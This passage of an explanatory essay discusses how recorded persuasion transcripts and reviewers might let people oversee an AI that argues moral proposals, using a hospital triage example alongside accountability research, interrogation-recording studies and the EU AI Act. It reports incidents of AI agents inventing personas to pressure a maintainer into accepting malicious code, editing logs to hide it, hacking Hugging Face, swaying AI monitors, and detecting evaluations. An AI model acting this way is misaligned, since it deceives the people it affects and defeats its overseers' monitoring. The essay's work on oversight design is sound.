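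- *p* be her probability that the AI's argument is right
- *h* be the harm to patients if she wrongly accepts it
- *b* be the loss to patients if she wrongly refuses it
- *k* be the blame she personally expects for wrongly accepting
- *m* be the blame she personally expects for wrongly refusing

If she accepts, there is a probability of 1 − *p* that she is making a mistake, so her expected cost is (1 − *p*)(*h* + *k*). If she refuses, it is *p*(*b* + *m*). She accepts when refusing would cost her more, which happens when

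*p* > (*h* + *k*) / (*h* + *k* + *b* + *m*)

Suppose both mistakes would be equally bad for patients, with *h* = *b* = 10.

| Blame for wrongly accepting (*k*) | Blame for wrongly refusing (*m*) | Threshold | If *p* = 0.6 | If *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | Accepts | Refuses |
| 10 | 0 | 0.67 | Refuses | Refuses |
| 0 | 10 | 0.33 | Accepts | Accepts |
| 10 | 10 | 0.50 | Accepts | Refuses |

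At *p* = 0.6 with no blame, she accepts, because the expected harm to patients is 4 if she accepts and 6 if she refuses. When she expects blame only for wrongly accepting, she refuses, although she still thinks accepting is better for patients. That is a defensive decision in Artinger and colleagues' sense. When she expects blame only for wrongly refusing, she accepts even at *p* = 0.4, which is equally defensive.

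In the last row, blame is heavy but doesn't change what she does. Her threshold stays where it should be because the two kinds of blame are in the same proportion as the two kinds of harm. Blame distorts her choice between accepting and refusing only when those proportions differ. A hospital could aim to match them, but it would have to blame people for unjustified refusals as readily as for unjustified acceptances, which few institutions do.

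Even balanced blame can encourage her to pass the decision on. Suppose she can refer the proposal to the committee at no risk to herself, but with a loss of 5 to patients, mostly from delay. At *p* = 0.6 and without blame, she accepts, because the loss from accepting is 4. With *k* = *m* = 10, her loss is 8 if she accepts, 12 if she refuses and still 5 if she refers, so she refers.

In the triage case, fear of blame could well push the overseer towards refusing the lottery. If a patient with excellent chances loses the draw and dies, his family will know exactly which decision to complain about, whereas patients who die under the existing rule die under a policy that someone else wrote. The calculation is too simple for this case because it ties blame to mistakes, and nobody may ever establish whether the lottery was a moral mistake. The reviewer might simply blame her for the deaths he can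 see.

The record itself could instead push the doctor toward accepting the AI's proposal. The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments wrote long replies full of factual claims. A transcript like that contains a ready-made defence of accepting, alongside only a few hurried lines from the doctor. If she refuses, she has to write her own defence, and a reviewer may ask why she didn't answer one of the AI's points. She might also hope that following the AI's advice will protect her from blame. An AI trying to win the argument could exploit these worries, for instance by mentioning how a refusal would look to an inspector. That would change her decision without giving her any reason to think the lottery is fairer.

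### Isn't caution what oversight is for?

Someone who worries about persuasive AI could welcome a doctor who is afraid of wrongly accepting. Suppose the evidence supports only *p* = 0.45, but the AI has persuaded her that *p* = 0.6. She would mistakenly accept if she faced no blame, but with *k* = 10 she refuses, so her fear of the reviewer protects the patients.

This objection is serious, and it may be decisive for an AI that argues well for bad proposals. But the same fear also makes her refuse when the evidence supports 0.6. Tetlock and Mellers illustrate the general point with three forecasters who are equally good at telling which countries are developing nuclear weapons. One accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a single case, another accepts many misses to avoid one false alarm, and the third weighs the two errors equally. Tetlock and Mellers argue that unless accountability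 helps people analyse the evidence better, it can only change the mix of errors they make. They accept that an organisation may have good reasons to want a different mix. In the hospital, though, refusing keeps in place a rule that may be causing poor patients to die.

Caution about harm also has to be separated from caution about blame. Perhaps a failed lottery would be twice as bad as a wrongly rejected one, because it would be hard to reverse and patients would lose trust in the hospital. Then *h* is really 20, the right threshold is 0.67, and a doctor who refuses at 0.6 is doing what is best for patients. Her transcript could look identical to that of a colleague who refuses at 0.6 to avoid blame, because *k* is 10.

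A doctor who fears harm and a doctor who fears blame should react differently to changes in the proposal. Suppose the AI suggests a one-month trial on a single ward, which the doctor could stop at any time. This limits the damage if the argument is wrong, so a doctor who fears harm should prefer it to the original plan. A doctor who fears blame may not, since one death in the trial could cause her as much trouble as one under a hospital-wide lottery. She would be more interested in having a colleague co-sign, which does little for patients if the colleague signs without reading.

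A hospital that wants more caution can also openly tell overseers to accept a moral argument only if they are at least two-thirds sure. This rule sets the same threshold as the blame in the example, but it lets the doctor write honestly that the AI is probably right and that she is not sure enough to act on it. If she refuses out of fear of blame, she has to give some other reason, most likely that the argument was weak, which will mislead anyone who later uses the record to judge the AI's arguments.

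## The case that records serve later reviewers and restrain the persuader

Fear of blame can make the doctor's side of a persuasion record unreliable, but the hospital still has every word the AI used to persuade her. Supporters of the third position rely mainly on the AI's side. They can concede that review does not improve the doctor's reasoning and still want the record, both to compare many exchanges and to keep the AI's arguments honest.

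### Comparing many exchanges

Suppose the AI makes its case for a lottery to 200 doctors in a group of hospitals. It tells some that a lottery would cause about two extra deaths a year, and tells others, who seem more worried about deaths, that it would cause none. Each doctor sees only her own conversation, and neither number looks odd on its own. A reviewer who compares the transcripts should notice the contradiction quickly.

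The rarer a fault is, the more transcripts a reviewer needs to read to find it. If it occurs in a share *f* of exchanges and he reads *n* of them at random, the probability that he comes across it at least once is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a fault in 2% of exchanges, that is 51% after 35 transcripts and 95% after 150. If he recognises the fault only half the time, his chance of noticing it in 150 transcripts falls to 78%. That figure assumes that his mistakes are independent of each other. But a reviewer who finds a bad argument convincing will probably find it convincing in all 150 transcripts, and reading more won't help.

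METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed something similar for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (2026), METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It also wants investigators to have access to run the models involved. In the hospital, a reviewer with that access could give the AI the same case again, change only the doctor's stated worry, and see whether the estimate of deaths changes.

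### Private contacts with American officials

US law already has a procedure for private attempts to persuade a decision-maker. In 1976, Congress added rules on *ex parte* communications to the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions (5 U.S.C. § 557(d)). An *ex parte* communication is one made off the public record and without reasonable notice to the other parties.

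Suppose a company has applied for a licence, and its lobbyist privately telephones an official who will help to decide. Under the Office of the Federal Register's text of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, the following happens:

1. The law forbids the call if it concerns the merits of the case. It also forbids the official to make such a call to the lobbyist.
2. If the call takes place anyway, the official must disclose it, even if she never asked for it. She puts a memorandum of its substance on the public record, along with the substance of anything she replied. If the lobbyist wrote to her instead, the whole letter goes on the record.
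3. Anyone can then read the material, including rival applicants, who now know what they have to answer.
4. If the company knowingly broke the rule, the official presiding at the hearing can require it to show why she should not dismiss or deny its claim because of the violation. She has discretion here, and must consider the interests of justice and the purpose of the underlying statute.

These rules apply from the announcement of the hearing at the latest, and earlier for anyone who knows the announcement is coming. They cover only formal hearings, so they apply to making a regulation only if a statute requires the agency to make it "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing" (GovInfo). Agencies make most regulations by a less formal procedure.

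Under this law, a persuader who argues outside the record can lose his case. In the hospital, all the personal risk falls on the doctor. A comparable rule would let the hospital set aside a proposal if the AI had pressed for it outside the recorded channel. The AI's supplier would then have a reason to keep the AI from doing so.

The law also relies on rivals who want to read the record. Patients who would lose out under a lottery take no part in the doctor's conversation and may never learn of it, so the hospital would have to appoint someone to read the transcripts for them. The statute is only a precedent for how to design such a system, not evidence that lobbyists argue more honestly when they expect disclosure.

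### Police interrogators who know about the camera

Studies of police interrogation provide some experimental evidence that recording restrains a persuader. Interrogation is a useful comparison because one person tries to persuade and the other has to decide, whereas people in a recorded committee meeting usually do both.

In *Does Video Recording Alter the Behavior of Police During Interrogation?*, Kassin, Kukucka, Lawson and DeCarlo (2014) asked 61 investigators from a city police department to inspect a staged crime scene and question a mock suspect. Half of the suspects had committed the mock crime. Hidden cameras recorded every session, but the researchers told only half of the investigators about them.

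The investigators who knew they were being recorded were less likely to use minimisation, which means playing down the offence or offering excuses for it so that confessing seems less damaging. They were also somewhat less likely to use maximisation, which includes accusing the suspect and exaggerating the evidence, but that difference was only marginally significant. The suspects, who did not know which investigators had been told, thought the informed ones were trying less hard to get a confession. The informed investigators were also better at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones. Nobody had predicted this, so it needs replication, but it suggests that restraint need not make a persuader worse at finding the truth.

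The study covered one department and used a staged crime and short sessions. Detectives investigating a real murder might worry less about being recorded and more about getting a confession.

In a later field experiment, *Does video recording inhibit crime suspects?* (2019), Kassin and several colleagues worked with a small city police department and randomly assigned 122 real suspects to be told or not told that a camera was recording them. Informed suspects talked as much as the others and were as likely to waive their right to silence and to confess. This counts against the worry that recording makes people say less. It is less reassuring about the doctor, because a suspect knows that the detective can repeat his words in court even without a recording, while the doctor's doubts might stay private if nobody stored them.

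### How the camera angle misleads viewers

Recording an interrogation can restrain the police and still mislead the people who watch the tape. In *Videotaped Confessions* (Lassiter and Irvine, 1986), 24 students watched a mock interrogation, and the camera's position affected whether they thought the confession was coerced. In later experiments, viewers judged a confession more voluntary when the camera faced the suspect than when it showed the suspect and the interrogator equally. The bias also appeared when Lassiter, Ware and colleagues (2009) used authentic police tapes. The New York Times reported that judges and police interrogators show it too.

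In *Accountability and the Camera Perspective Bias in Videotaped Confessions*, Lassiter, Munhall and colleagues (2001) tested with 63 students whether reviewers avoid this mistake when they have to justify their judgments. The researchers re-enacted parts of the interrogation of Bradley Page, a student whose disputed confession led to his conviction for killing his girlfriend, and filmed the scene from two angles at once. Before watching, about half of the participants were told that they would have to explain their judgments to a local judge. They believed this and wrote down the details of their appointment with the judge.

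The accountable participants did think harder. They mentioned an average of 4.3 aspects of the confession that mattered to them, compared with 2.8 among the others, and they connected these aspects in more complex ways. But the camera angle affected them just as much:

| Share who judged the confession voluntary | Camera on the suspect | Camera on both |
|---|---|---|
| Not accountable | 76% | 43% |
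| Accountable to a judge | 73% | 41% |

With so few participants, the experiment can't rule out a small benefit from accountability. But the two gaps are almost the same size, and a more complex answer did not predict a different verdict. Lassiter and colleagues suspect that the bias arises in perception and that viewers therefore can't remove it by thinking about what they have seen. They also describe a trial simulation that lasted about three hours, used non-student adults and included evidence besides the confession. In that simulation, the conviction rate was 15% when the camera showed both people and 31% when it showed only the suspect.

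The hospital's reviewer would avoid this bias, because people who read transcripts judged confessions much like people who saw both faces. But a text record can be one-sided in other ways. If the hospital keeps the doctor's messages but only a summary of the AI's, the reviewer will see her change her mind for no obvious reason and may underestimate the pressure on her. He needs the AI's full replies and their timestamps, since a doctor who gets 300 words within a second of every objection has a harder task than the text alone suggests.

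Lassiter and Irvine proposed pointing the camera at the interrogator, so that viewers see what the suspect saw and can spot coercion more easily. After reading that first small study, New Zealand's police settled for showing both people in profile. Kassin (2025) recommends recording entire interrogations from a neutral angle. For the doctor, an entire recording would include any earlier conversation in which the AI prepared the doctor for its proposal.

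### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act leaves most of these choices to the organisations that build and use AI. It distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. In the example, the hospital is the deployer. For systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, four articles matter most here:

| Article | Who has the duty | Main requirement |
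|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can automatically log events throughout its lifetime, including events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation |
| 14 | Provider | The design lets people oversee the system effectively: they can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | It keeps the logs under its control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
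| 26 | Deployer | It assigns oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitors the system, and keeps the logs under its control for at least six months, with the same exception |

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes the triage of emergency patients, so it could well cover the hospital's system. But a hospital might comply without keeping a persuasion record, by storing the time of each proposal and the doctor's decision but not the wording of the argument that persuaded her. These articles do not require her to write down her reasons or a reviewer to read every log. Six months is also short for finding patterns, since a hospital that deleted its logs as soon as it could would be unable to compare one winter's arguments with the next.

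The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's own list and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The National Law Review reported the change in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

### Agents that pressed an open-source maintainer

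A case from the summer of 2026 is closer to the doctor's situation than a police interview is. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity exercise in which it had deliberately given AI agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026), one agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer, the person who could accept or refuse changes, to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

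AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the exercise within about an hour. Staff then reviewed all 122 runs with automated transcript scans and expert reading. They found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They also found that some agents had picked up accounts and materials left behind by an earlier agent, a connection the maintainer could hardly have seen. AISI is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time.

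The records were very useful for finding out what had happened, but they did not alert anyone or restrain the agents. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American in *AI agents went rogue again* that the common failure in this and similar incidents was a lack of monitoring. It is unclear whether the agent took the logs into account. AISI cannot say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and warns that a few events under unusual conditions are weak evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere.

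When someone publicly challenged the agent's proposed change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that investigators normally treat logs as traces of the conduct under review, but that here the system under review could help create and alter them. A hospital should therefore store its persuasion records where the AI cannot change them.

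### An AI that writes for the reviewer

An AI that never alters the stored text can still affect the review through what it writes. If it can persuade the doctor, it may also be able to persuade a reviewer who reads the same words. If it can tell that a review is coming, it may choose its arguments with the reviewer in mind.

The police officers presumably cared what a viewer of the tape might think of them. An AI model has no career to protect, so recording will change its arguments only if it has learned to argue differently when it expects a review, or if its developers use the records to change it. Either could make it more honest, or better at pleasing reviewers. Suppose reviewers object when the AI falsely tells doctors that patients will die within the hour unless the doctors agree to its proposal, and praise it when it discusses fairness to the poor. After retraining on their comments,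 it might stop inventing deadlines, which would be an improvement, but also add a paragraph about fairness to every proposal, even when fairness is irrelevant.

Reviewers can be persuaded even when nobody is trying to persuade them. METR's investigators had more than 1,000 very long transcripts from the Hugging Face incident and only six days at OpenAI's offices, so they used AI models to analyse them. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reported that, according to METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed these models. He called the models' analysis "very credulous". The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the hacks. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reported that they noticed no specific lies in its analysis but were not confident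 they would have caught any.

More text can make a reviewer less accurate. In an AISI test described in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), one OpenAI model checked records of another model's actions in a security simulation. It missed 19% of the records that contained a violation, and 51% when it could also read the other model's full written reasoning. OpenAI's documentation does not give the number of records or explain the decline, and other researchers have found situations in which reading a model's reasoning helped a monitor catch problems. Still, the result suggests a reviewer should check what he can before he reads the argument. In the triage case, he could get the hospital's own figures on poverty and survival and estimate the additional deaths himself before looking at what the AI told the doctor.

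There is also evidence that models can sometimes tell when someone is examining them. Exame describes an OpenAI study in which six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model. They did so in 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes of real use that OpenAI analysed. A model that voices suspicion does not necessarily behave differently, but one that can distinguish reviewed conversations from unreviewed ones could use manipulative arguments only in the unreviewed ones. The hospital can make this harder by recording every exchange and choosing at random, afterwards, which ones to review.

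Adapting to the reviewer can be useful. If he checks every factual claim, the AI has to get its facts right to win his approval. That would be a considerable gain, because participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were poor at noticing false claims. But a moral argument can mislead without any false statements, for instance by describing in detail the patients whom the present rule harms while giving only the number who would die under a lottery. Fact-checking won't catch this, and a reviewer who already favours lotteries may not notice it. How the winter turned out may also distract him, since people tend to judge decisions by their results.

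A hospital could test whether its AI tailors its advice to the reviewer's opinions. It could run the same triage case several times, telling the AI in some runs that the reviewer favours lotteries and in others that he opposes them. If the AI's estimate of the additional deaths changed with the reviewer's opinion, the hospital would know not to rely on it.

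## Whether the overseer can guess the reviewer's view, and when she learns of the review

If the doctor knows the reviewer's opinions, she can tailor her words to them, as the AI can. Tetlock's model predicts that she will move towards his view if she knows it, criticise her own reasoning if she doesn't, and mostly defend herself once she has taken a position. In 1989, Tetlock and colleagues tested these predictions in a single experiment.

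### Four audiences and two orders

The researchers asked 325 people about four disputed policies: affirmative-action quotas, charging tuition at the University of California, a freeze on making nuclear weapons, and capital punishment. Some participants expected no audience, and the rest expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped discussion. Of those expecting a discussion, some knew nothing about their partner's views, while others learned that the partner was consistently liberal (for quotas and the freeze, against tuition and executions) or consistently conservative (the opposite opinions).

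The researchers also varied the order of the tasks. Half the participants spent five minutes writing down their thoughts and then rated each policy on scales such as unfair to fair. The other half gave their ratings first. Accountable participants knew that their partner would see their ratings, but the researchers promised to keep their written thoughts confidential.

The table gives the average integrative complexity of the notes, on the scale from 1 to 7.

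| Expected audience | Thoughts first | Position first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Among participants who wrote their thoughts first, those with an unknown audience wrote significantly more complex notes than any other group, which is the pattern pre-emptive self-criticism should produce. The difference appeared on all four issues but was not significant on tuition.

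Among participants who took a position first, accountability had the opposite effect. Their notes were simpler if they expected a discussion than if they didn't, though the difference was borderline when the expected partner was conservative. Tetlock and colleagues call this defensive bolstering, because the participants were using their thoughts to justify a position they had already taken. Unaccountable participants scored about the same whether they took a position before or after writing their notes. The researchers had expected that taking a position first would simplify people's thinking even without an audience.

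These results complicate the advice to tell overseers about a review early. Early notice helped in Tetlock's murder-trial experiment, but all the accountable participants in the 1989 study also had early notice, and half of them still bolstered their views. Early notice seems to help only if people also have time to think before they have to say anything, and the doctor doesn't have that time if she has to answer the AI at once.

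However, the notes in the right-hand column show what participants thought after giving their ratings, and they may have thought more carefully beforehand than those notes suggest. The same applies to a persuasion record. If the doctor types her reasons after clicking "refuse", the reviewer reads her defence of the decision, which could be simpler than the thinking that led to it.

The benefit was also modest. The best group averaged only about 2, so at least 47% of its notes must have scored below 3, the score for an answer that raises two considerations without connecting them. Taping alone can't explain the pattern, since the group that scored 2.05 and the group that scored 1.32 both expected taping.

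### Moving towards the audience

Participants who wrote their thoughts first shifted their ratings toward their partner's views when they knew them. On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers are more liberal, their average rating was 4.80 without an audience, 5.49 for a liberal partner and 4.37 for a conservative one. Tetlock and colleagues call this a strategic attitude shift. With a partner whose views they didn't know, the average was 4.68, so these participants didn't move to the middle of the scale in large numbers.

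Participants who gave their ratings first did not shift significantly towards either partner. This surprised the researchers, who had expected people to conform almost automatically, with or without time to think. The shift among the other participants became smaller, though it did not disappear, when the researchers took into account how many liberal and conservative thoughts each person had listed. The researchers concluded that participants had tried to understand their partner's point of view and partly adopted it.

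Extra thinking time could therefore help the doctor or mislead her. If she doesn't know what the reviewer thinks of lotteries, she can use the time to look for objections on both sides. If she knows he considers them irresponsible, she may use it to find reasons why he is right, and end up believing them. Her refusal wouldn't be a defensive decision, because she would sincerely think it was best for the patients, but she might still have accepted the lottery if someone else had been reviewing her.

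People who know their audience's view may still consider the other side if the audience disagrees with them. Most participants leaned liberal, and they listed 2.7 times as many liberal thoughts as conservative ones. Those who expected a conservative partner wrote notes that were less complex than those of participants who didn't know their partner's views, but about as mixed. A doctor who is inclined to accept the lottery might therefore benefit from a reviewer who openly opposes it. But participants who expected a conservative partner also moved towards that partner's position, so the hospital couldn't easily tell whether the reviewer had made the doctor more thoughtful or just more compliant.

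### Judging moral questions in front of an audience

The participants in 1989 gave opinions on a moral issue, executions, but weren't deciding what would happen to anyone. In Pennington and Schlenker's *Accountability for consequential decisions* (1999), college students believed they were judging a real cheating case for a student honour court, but the case was invented. Students who expected to explain their decision in person to a court official recommended harsher punishment than those who expected to meet the accused or nobody. In a second experiment, students who expected to meet the professor who had brought the charge were also harsher than those who expected to meet the accused.

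These differences remained when students wrote down their decisions after learning that the meeting had been cancelled. Pennington and Schlenker infer that the expected audience had changed how students saw the case, not only what they were willing to report. This fits the 1989 result that people shifted after thinking about their partner's view. Some students may still have wanted to please whoever would read the decision, but they no longer had to defend it face to face. In the hospital, the same doctor might decide differently depending on whether she expects to answer to a lawyer or to a patient's family, even if neither ever calls her in.

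Rom and Conway (2018), in *The strategic moral self*, found that people changed their public answers to moral dilemmas but kept their private views. They used dilemmas in which harming someone produces the best overall outcome, such as letting one patient die so that his organs can save five others. People tend to see someone who refuses to do the harm as warmer but less competent than someone who accepts it. Participants correctly anticipated these impressions and adjusted their public answers to give whichever impression suited the situation.

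The clearest test is in Rom, in *Impression Formation and Impression Management*, a dissertation that describes the same studies in more detail. Two hundred online participants imagined an interview for a prestigious scholarship. Half read that the foundation wanted skilled, ambitious people who think well, and the other half that it wanted good-natured, helpful people who listen well. They then rated how acceptable the harm in a dilemma was, from 1 to 7, in three ways:

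| Rating | Foundation values competence | Foundation values warmth |
|---|---|---|
| What the interviewers want to hear | 5.64 | 4.60 |
| Private answer | 5.16 | 5.28 |
| Answer to the interviewers | 5.40 | 4.37 |

Private answers were almost the same in both groups, but public answers differed by about a point. Most of the gap came from participants who thought the foundation valued warmth. On average, their public answers were 0.91 lower than their private ones, while the other group's were only 0.24 higher. So people mainly concealed that they found the harm acceptable, and did little to exaggerate how acceptable they found it.

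If doctors keep their private views, as Rom's results suggest, an anonymous survey could reveal how many of them refused lotteries they favoured. If thinking about the reviewer changes what they believe, as Pennington and Schlenker's results suggest, a survey would only collect the changed beliefs. Pennington and Schlenker's honour-court experiments are closer to the doctor's situation, because the students believed they were deciding someone's punishment. Rom asked people to imagine an interview and then give a private and a public answer to the same dilemma, which practically invites different answers. It is quite possible that both happen to the same doctor, who hides her opinion at first and gradually comes to agree with what she says in public.

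The doctor can also guess what different reviewers would like to read. In another of Rom's studies, participants preferred someone who refuses to do harm for the job of paediatrician, and someone who accepts doing harm for hospital management. Ranking patients by survival is closer to accepting harm, since it saves the most lives but leaves some patients with no chance of a bed. So a doctor may stress the number of lives saved if she expects a manager to review her, or write about fairness if she expects a patients' representative.

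The overseer can also shape the reviewer's impression of her through her wording. Rom showed 401 people a man's answer to a dilemma with either an emotional or a logical explanation. The emotional explanation made him seem slightly warmer and the logical one slightly more competent, whichever answer he gave. So a reviewer who is impressed by a doctor's anguish over a refusal may be learning more about her writing than about her reasoning.

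An unknown audience doesn't guarantee that people judge a moral question neutrally. Silva and Simões, in *The impact of accountability on judgments of ethical decisions*, had 251 participants evaluate other people's ethically dubious decisions. When the decisions had turned out well or neutrally, participants who expected to explain to unknown third parties how they reached their judgments were stricter than unaccountable participants. When the results were bad, participants condemned the decisions whether or not they were accountable. The stricter participants may have looked more closely at what the decision-maker did, or they may have assumed that strangers would forgive severity more easily than leniency. A doctor who assumed the latter about an unknown reviewer would be guessing the reviewer's view and could conform to that guess.

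### When people hold out against a known view

Knowing what the audience thinks doesn't always make people conform. In an experiment on business decisions, researchers prompted participants to think about either being accurate or getting along with others. Participants then learned that a member of their group favoured a solution that was actually a poor one. Some expected to explain their decision to that person. Participants who were thinking about accuracy and expected to explain themselves resisted the poor solution and made better decisions than everyone else. The others conformed, including those who were thinking about accuracy but didn't expect to explain themselves.

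Encouragingly, this suggests that having to face someone who disagrees can strengthen a person's independence if she mainly wants to be right. But people at work usually want both to be right and to get along with others. In a similar experiment, auditors decided whether to recommend writing off a client's inventory. Those with both goals recommended a write-off more often than those whose goal was to get along, but less often than those whose goal was accuracy. The doctor also has to keep working with her colleagues after the review.

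A hospital could tell the overseer that the reviewer will judge her on accuracy, regardless of his view on lotteries. That might work for the number of additional deaths, which she can check against the hospital's figures. Accuracy is harder to define when she weighs those deaths against fairness to poor patients. She could get every number right and still adopt the reviewer's view on how much fairness is worth.

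Choosing overseers who are confident of their own integrity may not solve this either. In another experiment with moral dilemmas, participants leaned towards whichever answer signalled high integrity, and those who claimed the most integrity showed the strongest tendency to do so.

### Reviewers inside an AI company

Suppose the company that built the triage AI employs an overseer, who decides whether the AI may recommend lotteries to every hospital that uses it. A colleague from another department will review the record. She has never met him and doesn't know what he thinks of lotteries. But she knows that the company wants hospitals to rely on its AI, and that her refusal would delay a new version due next month, so she can guess what the company would prefer.

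The closest evidence comes from other workplaces. *Do the Right Thing* describes how research staff at an advertising agency tend to favour their supervisors' analytical style, while creative staff favour empathy and personal judgment. Requiring managers to justify themselves can lead them to favour their own constituency's way of deciding, an effect the paper calls "policy bolstering". Managers can do this without knowing what anyone thinks of a particular advertisement, because they know what kind of argument their department respects. Staff at an AI company could similarly know whether their superiors respect arguments about safety, customers or speed.

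Knowing a supervisor's opinion can also make people less accurate. In *The social context of accountability*, 191 women rated an interviewer's performance, and half of them learned that a supervisor had rated it negatively. Accountable participants who knew this gave lower ratings, and the overall level of their ratings was less accurate. If the company's head of product tells a meeting that the AI's moral arguments are usually right, every overseer who hears this may treat it as the reviewer's opinion.

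However, people may still think carefully when they can roughly guess the reviewer's view. In the 1989 experiment, most participants were liberal, so anyone with an "unknown" partner could have guessed that the partner was probably liberal too. But these participants' ratings did not become more liberal, and they wrote the most complex notes. They may not have guessed, or may not have trusted their guess. Their partner also had no influence over their careers, whereas an overseer who annoys her employer could lose a promotion.

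How well an overseer can predict her reviewer's view is a matter of degree. Suppose she thinks there is a probability *q* that the reviewer favours acceptance, and that he approves only of decisions he agrees with. Accepting gives her a chance *q* of approval and refusing gives her 1 − *q*, so accepting improves her chance by 2*q* − 1. That gain is zero if *q* is 0.5, 20 percentage points if it is 0.6, and 80 if it is 0.9. The experiments don't show how large the gain has to be before people stop examining the argument and follow their guess about the reviewer. But an AI company with a strong commercial interest in acceptance could easily push *q* well above 0.5, even without revealing who the reviewer is.

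The overseer could also guess wrong. The company might care more about avoiding a scandal than about next month's release, and so prefer that she refuse. If she sees good reasons for both guesses, she still can't easily predict the reviewer's view. Managers could preserve that uncertainty by not sharing their opinions on pending proposals, though she would still know what the company sells.

### Rotating or mixing the reviewers

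A hospital could choose the reviewer at random after the doctor has decided. She then couldn't write for a particular person, but she could still guess the reviewer's view unless the pool was balanced. If eight of the ten possible reviewers oppose lotteries, there is an 80% chance that hers will. The hospital could recruit reviewers with different views on lotteries, but the AI may later raise a moral question on which the hospital hasn't asked their opinions.

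Rotation also becomes less useful as she gains experience. If she sees the reviewers' comments, she will learn what most of them like. If the hospital withholds the comments, she has less to guess from, but she also can't learn from her mistakes. Outside reviewers would make the hospital's preferences matter less, though she may not respect these reviewers.

Another option is to have both a supporter and an opponent of lotteries read every record, so that the overseer can't please both by agreeing with one. Green, Visser and Tetlock's free-trade experiment suggests that this would make her think harder, but also that she might try to pass the decision to the ethics committee.

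Facing several reviewers can also make people anxious. Bagley (2007), in *Evaluation Apprehension*, compared 136 auditors accountable to nobody, to a single superior or to several parties. Those accountable to several parties were the most anxious about being evaluated, while accountability to a single superior made no significant difference. Bagley found no effect of this anxiety on how well they did an easy or a difficult audit task. That is reassuring about performance, but the auditors had to complete their tasks, whereas the doctor can refer hers to someone else.

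Tetlock and colleagues found that accountable participants were more nervous than the others (4.30 versus 3.11 out of 7) but had more fun (3.93 versus 3.15). They also report that socially anxious participants criticised themselves more when the audience was unknown, and bolstered their views more when they had already committed themselves and the audience was conservative. Both findings come from an exploratory analysis, and the correlation they print for self-criticism has the wrong sign, so this is weak evidence for choosing reviewers to suit an overseer's temperament.

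The hospital could instead let the doctor hear both sides before she decides. Tetlock's 1985 chapter singled out Alexander George's proposal for multiple advocacy, in which people from different parts of an organisation hold a structured, balanced debate while its leaders don't reveal their own views. In the hospital, one clinician could argue for the lottery and another for the survival ranking, while the medical director stays silent. This would give the doctor objections that the AI didn't select. But it takes time that an intensive-care unit may not have, and a clinician arguing against the AI would face an opponent that out-persuaded elite debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

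### Writing reasons before deciding

The 1989 results suggest an easier change, which requires only a small adjustment to the software. The hospital could disable the accept and refuse buttons until the doctor has spent five minutes writing down her thoughts. With an unknown audience, participants who wrote first scored 0.66 higher than those who took a position first, which is the largest benefit in the experiment that a hospital could hope to gain.

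Knowing about the review won't necessarily stop her from making up her mind too early. According to INFORMS's *Accountability Keeps Decisions More Honest –Sometimes– Says Study of Two Professions* (2000), while auditors and salespeople were still deciding, they distorted information in favour of whichever option was leading. Accountability reduced this only among the salespeople, and only to a limited extent. If the AI's opening message puts the lottery ahead, the doctor may read the hospital's figures on poverty and survival as support for it before she writes anything. Writing before she reads the AI's argument would avoid this, but she would probably need to write again afterwards to respond to its claims.

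The delay also works badly if the overseer knows the reviewer's view, because in the 1989 study the participants who moved towards their partner's view were those who thought first. So the hospital would have to make the reviewer's view hard to guess as well as give the overseer time to write.

The hospital would find it harder to copy the confidentiality of the 1989 notes, because it wants reasons a reviewer can read. If it stores the overseer's first thoughts, she may treat them as a position she has to defend, and the exercise could cause the bolstering it was meant to prevent. If it lets her delete them, she can write more freely, but the reviewer will see only the reasons she chose to give afterwards. As a compromise, the hospital could keep the notes private and ask her to record only the strongest objection to her decision and what would change her mind. She could still choose an objection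 that is easy to answer, and a reviewer who sees only the record might not notice that a stronger one was missing.

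## Whether more complex thinking is better judgment

Five minutes of writing may raise the doctor's complexity score, but that helps her patients only if she also makes better decisions. In an experiment Tetlock and Boettger published in 1989, accountability raised people's complexity scores but made their judgments worse.

### Irrelevant facts about Robert and David

The experiment concerned the dilution effect, in which irrelevant information weakens a justified prediction. Earlier researchers had found that people predict poor grades for a student who studies three hours a week, but grades closer to average if they also learn how many plants he keeps. One explanation is that people judge by resemblance. A student who hardly studies fits their picture of someone with poor grades, and each unrelated detail makes him fit it a little less.

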